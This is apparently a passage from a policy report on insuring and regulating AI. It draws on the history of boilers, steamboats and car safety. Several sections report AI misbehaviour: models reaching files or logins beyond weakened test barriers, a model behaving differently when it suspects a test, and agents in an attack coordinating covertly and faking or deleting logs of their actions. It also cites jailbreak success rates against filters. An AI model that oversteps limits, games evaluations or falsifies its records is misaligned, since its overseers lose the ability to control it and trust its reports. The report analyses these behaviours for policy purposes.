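Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language, published forms that exclude generative AI from business liability insurance. The broadest form excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising out of generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). A builder who used AI for a single estimate could have a later claim about the job excluded, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

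Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Insurers file separately in each state, so if every insurer had filed one form in all 50 places covered, the records would represent only about 80 insurers. The filings also don't show how many customers' policies contain the exclusion, which will become clearer as policies renew.

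By contrast, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, thinks exclusions are spreading faster than new cover.

HSB, the old boiler insurer, is among the companies selling AI cover, having introduced liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. The policy might pay, for example, if a shop used a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher and they caused a flood. In 1869, HSB would have sent someone to examine a boiler before insuring it, but its announcement of the new policy does not mention examining the AI.

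The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closer to the old model. It launched in July 2025 with backers including an Anthropic co-founder, according to Fortune (2025), and wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get insurance based on the standard, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. AIUC sells insurance to the companies it certifies, so it has a reason to be lenient, but it also stands to lose money if their agents lead to claims. Hartford had the same mixed motives when it inspected and insured boilers.

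Hartford could also learn from about 170 boiler explosions a year, and boilers changed slowly enough for old records to stay useful. AI insurers lack both advantages, though they are starting to collect data. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey said clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. But losses from last year's chatbots may not help insurers predict losses from the agents now in use.

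Boilers at different factories also failed independently, whereas thousands of firms may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $40,000 because of an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and in nearly every year it will pay between $2.8 million and $5.2 million. If they all come from one fault that hits every firm at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $400 million and otherwise pays nothing. The average annual payout is $4 million in both cases, but a $400 million loss could bankrupt the insurer.

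*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies on public documents, which may describe broader coverage than the contracts provide. It concludes that dependence on a few models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI, since insurers have dealt with most of the other obstacles before.

Insurers have the least influence over the largest risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that existing limits and exclusions leave the economy "largely uninsured" against catastrophes from advanced AI. A single company can probably buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Insurers also tend to leave the market when a new risk could ruin them, and many stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Early nuclear power plants could not get cover until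 the government intervened. The specialist insurer that now covers American plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds.

Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that the government should require leading AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance, preferably from one specialised insurer. AIUC might benefit from such a rule, but the history of workers' compensation suggests that governments may have to legislate before insurers take an interest.

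Exclusions can occasionally make things safer too. In the 1990s, insurers excluded losses from the millennium bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, and pressed customers to fix it. Those customers could repair or replace their own software, but a small business that rents a model from OpenAI cannot repair it.

### A tested fix: partly present

A working fix came before every lasting mandate in the earlier cases. Congress could probably write a rule for several AI safeguards now, but the safeguards closest to the model are the hardest to test:

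| Possible requirement | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Files that an agent deletes stay recoverable for 30 days | Delete some and restore them | Cannot recall an email or a payment |
| Agents in testing cannot reach outside computers | Have experts try to get out | Experts may miss a route |
| Filters block help with biological weapons | Try thousands of known tricks | Attackers invent new tricks |
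| The model stays within its instructions | Give it staged tasks | It may behave differently when it detects a test |

The first three limit the harm a faulty model can do without requiring anyone to find the fault. They work like the circuit that engineers eventually added to the Therac-25, which could shut off the beam regardless of what the software did.

Engineers can now check some of the surrounding software far more thoroughly than they could a few years ago. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel once took 20 person-years. Because a proof can cover every case within its stated limits, rather than the limited number a test tries, it could catch an error like the one at Yakima, which appeared once in 256 passes.

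A proof shows only that software has the properties someone specified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another through a shared store of software packages. METR understands that the store's designers did not try to prevent users from communicating through it. Proving that the store worked as designed would therefore not have stopped the agents.

The effect of filters has also been measured. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its filters had cut the success rate of 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running the filters took about 24 percent more computing power. A regulator could turn a test like this into a performance standard, but it would have to account for persistent attackers. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an 89 percent chance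 of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89). Real attempts are not independent, however, and a company can block suspicious users, a defence the test would also need to cover.

A standard for how the model itself behaves is much harder to write because a model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 behind deliberately weakened barriers. The model used files or login details from outside those barriers in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a big improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

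Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them. If it fails in 3.1 percent of scenarios overall, it fails in 31 percent of those it treats as real. This is a worst case, not a finding about Mythos 5.2, but the overall score alone is not enough to rule it out.

Regulators have faced this problem before, when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in 2015. An AI regulator could similarly examine samples of a model's real work, if it could protect users' privacy. But removing Mythos 5.2's suspicion of tests is a research problem because no programmer wrote it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had written the deceptive software and knew what to remove.

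A model may also pass a test legitimately and still fail elsewhere. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Regulators therefore cannot assume that a model that passes a test on one task will behave as well on another.

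### Industry demand: present

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a federal law that would let the government block his company's models, whereas GM is best known in the 1966 debate on car safety for hiring detectives to investigate the safety campaigner Ralph Nader.

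This is partly because an AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind, a problem similar to the one railways had with couplers. Congress could bind all American developers at once, as it did the railways, but it could not bind foreign ones, which helps explain why the letter asks for an international effort.

The boiler makers who wanted a uniform code already had standards to build on, but the AI employees are asking for tools that people still have to develop. Their request is therefore closer to the Franklin Institute's research than to the 1852 Act. The employees also cannot make commitments on behalf of their companies. Even companies that agree on the need for rules may fight over the details, as the railways did over thousands of competing couplers.

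### The steamboat case against SB 1047

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the Washington University Law Review, uses some of the same history to criticise SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill. It compares the bill to the 1838 steamboat act, whose inspection requirements were vague, because SB 1047 also left important technical details for later. It concludes that good AI rules need technical expertise, central oversight and regular updating.

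But a vague law is different from one that assigns somebody to fill in the details. Congress assigned nobody in 1838, whereas SB 1047 would have assigned a state agency and a new board. In 1966, Congress also left the details for later, giving the government less than five months to issue the first car safety standards, and most studies find that those standards saved many lives. The regular updating that the note calls for is hard to do unless someone other than the legislature can change the rules.

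The note's argument about the bill's thresholds is better. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The note cites a projection that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that rate, about 28 percent a year, a model just over the operations threshold would have cost less than $100 million to train within a year and a half. The agency could have changed the operations threshold but could not have lowered the $100 million one. A model could therefore have escaped the law because it was cheaper to train, even if it was no less dangerous.

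The contents page of *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* misleadingly lists the 1852 Act under "Regulatory Efforts That Failed to Prevent Harms", along with the acts of 1838 and 1871. The text is fairer. It acknowledges that the 1852 Act made steamboats safer, but objects that accidents continued and local enforcement stayed weak. The *Sultana* disaster supports the point about enforcement. But explosions per mile fell sharply after the 1852 Act, though it was not the only cause. Continued accidents don't show that the Act failed, since accidents also continued after the car safety act.

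The 1838 Act does belong on the list, since Langlois and colleagues found that it had no detectable effect. The contrast between the two acts supports the note's advice to be specific, but not the idea that early attempts to regulate a dangerous technology usually fail.

### Whether to wait for a disaster

A lawmaker who wants to wait for more evidence can point to the red-flag law, which became outdated, and the seat-belt interlock, which NHTSA required after little testing. SB 1047's cost threshold might have become outdated even faster than the red-flag law did. Rules based on real accidents are more likely to address the right danger, and voters are more likely to accept them.

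Waiting works best when each accident is small compared with what people learn from it. Steamboat boilers exploded more than 200 times over about three decades, killing an average of very roughly 15 people per explosion. Engineers could compare many explosions and improve the next boiler. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, there might be no smaller accidents to learn from first, and the deaths could far exceed those from all the steamboat explosions combined.

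Investigators may also struggle to learn from an AI disaster because an AI, unlike a burst boiler, can plant false evidence as well as destroy evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked on ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their actions. METR found that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained successful fakes, though all the fakes were small.

The research on floods and storms suggests that a disaster doesn't guarantee a good law either, so people who wait for a catastrophe to create the political will to act could still lack a good law after one happens.

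These arguments suggest that waiting is riskier than regulating early for dangers that could kill many people at once, but more reasonable for everyday failures such as deleted files, which will supply plenty of evidence. An outdated rule does harm, but legislators can repeal it, as Congress quickly did with the interlock requirement.

Lawmakers can also get evidence without waiting for people to die. The Franklin Institute blew up boilers in a quarry, and Fitts and Jones learned from pilots who had survived their mistakes. For AI, a useful early rule might require developers to store records of their agents' actions where the agents cannot alter them, and to give those records to independent investigators after a serious incident. The idea is well tested, since airliners have carried flight recorders for decades, and a developer could comply without first working out how to make a model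 safe.
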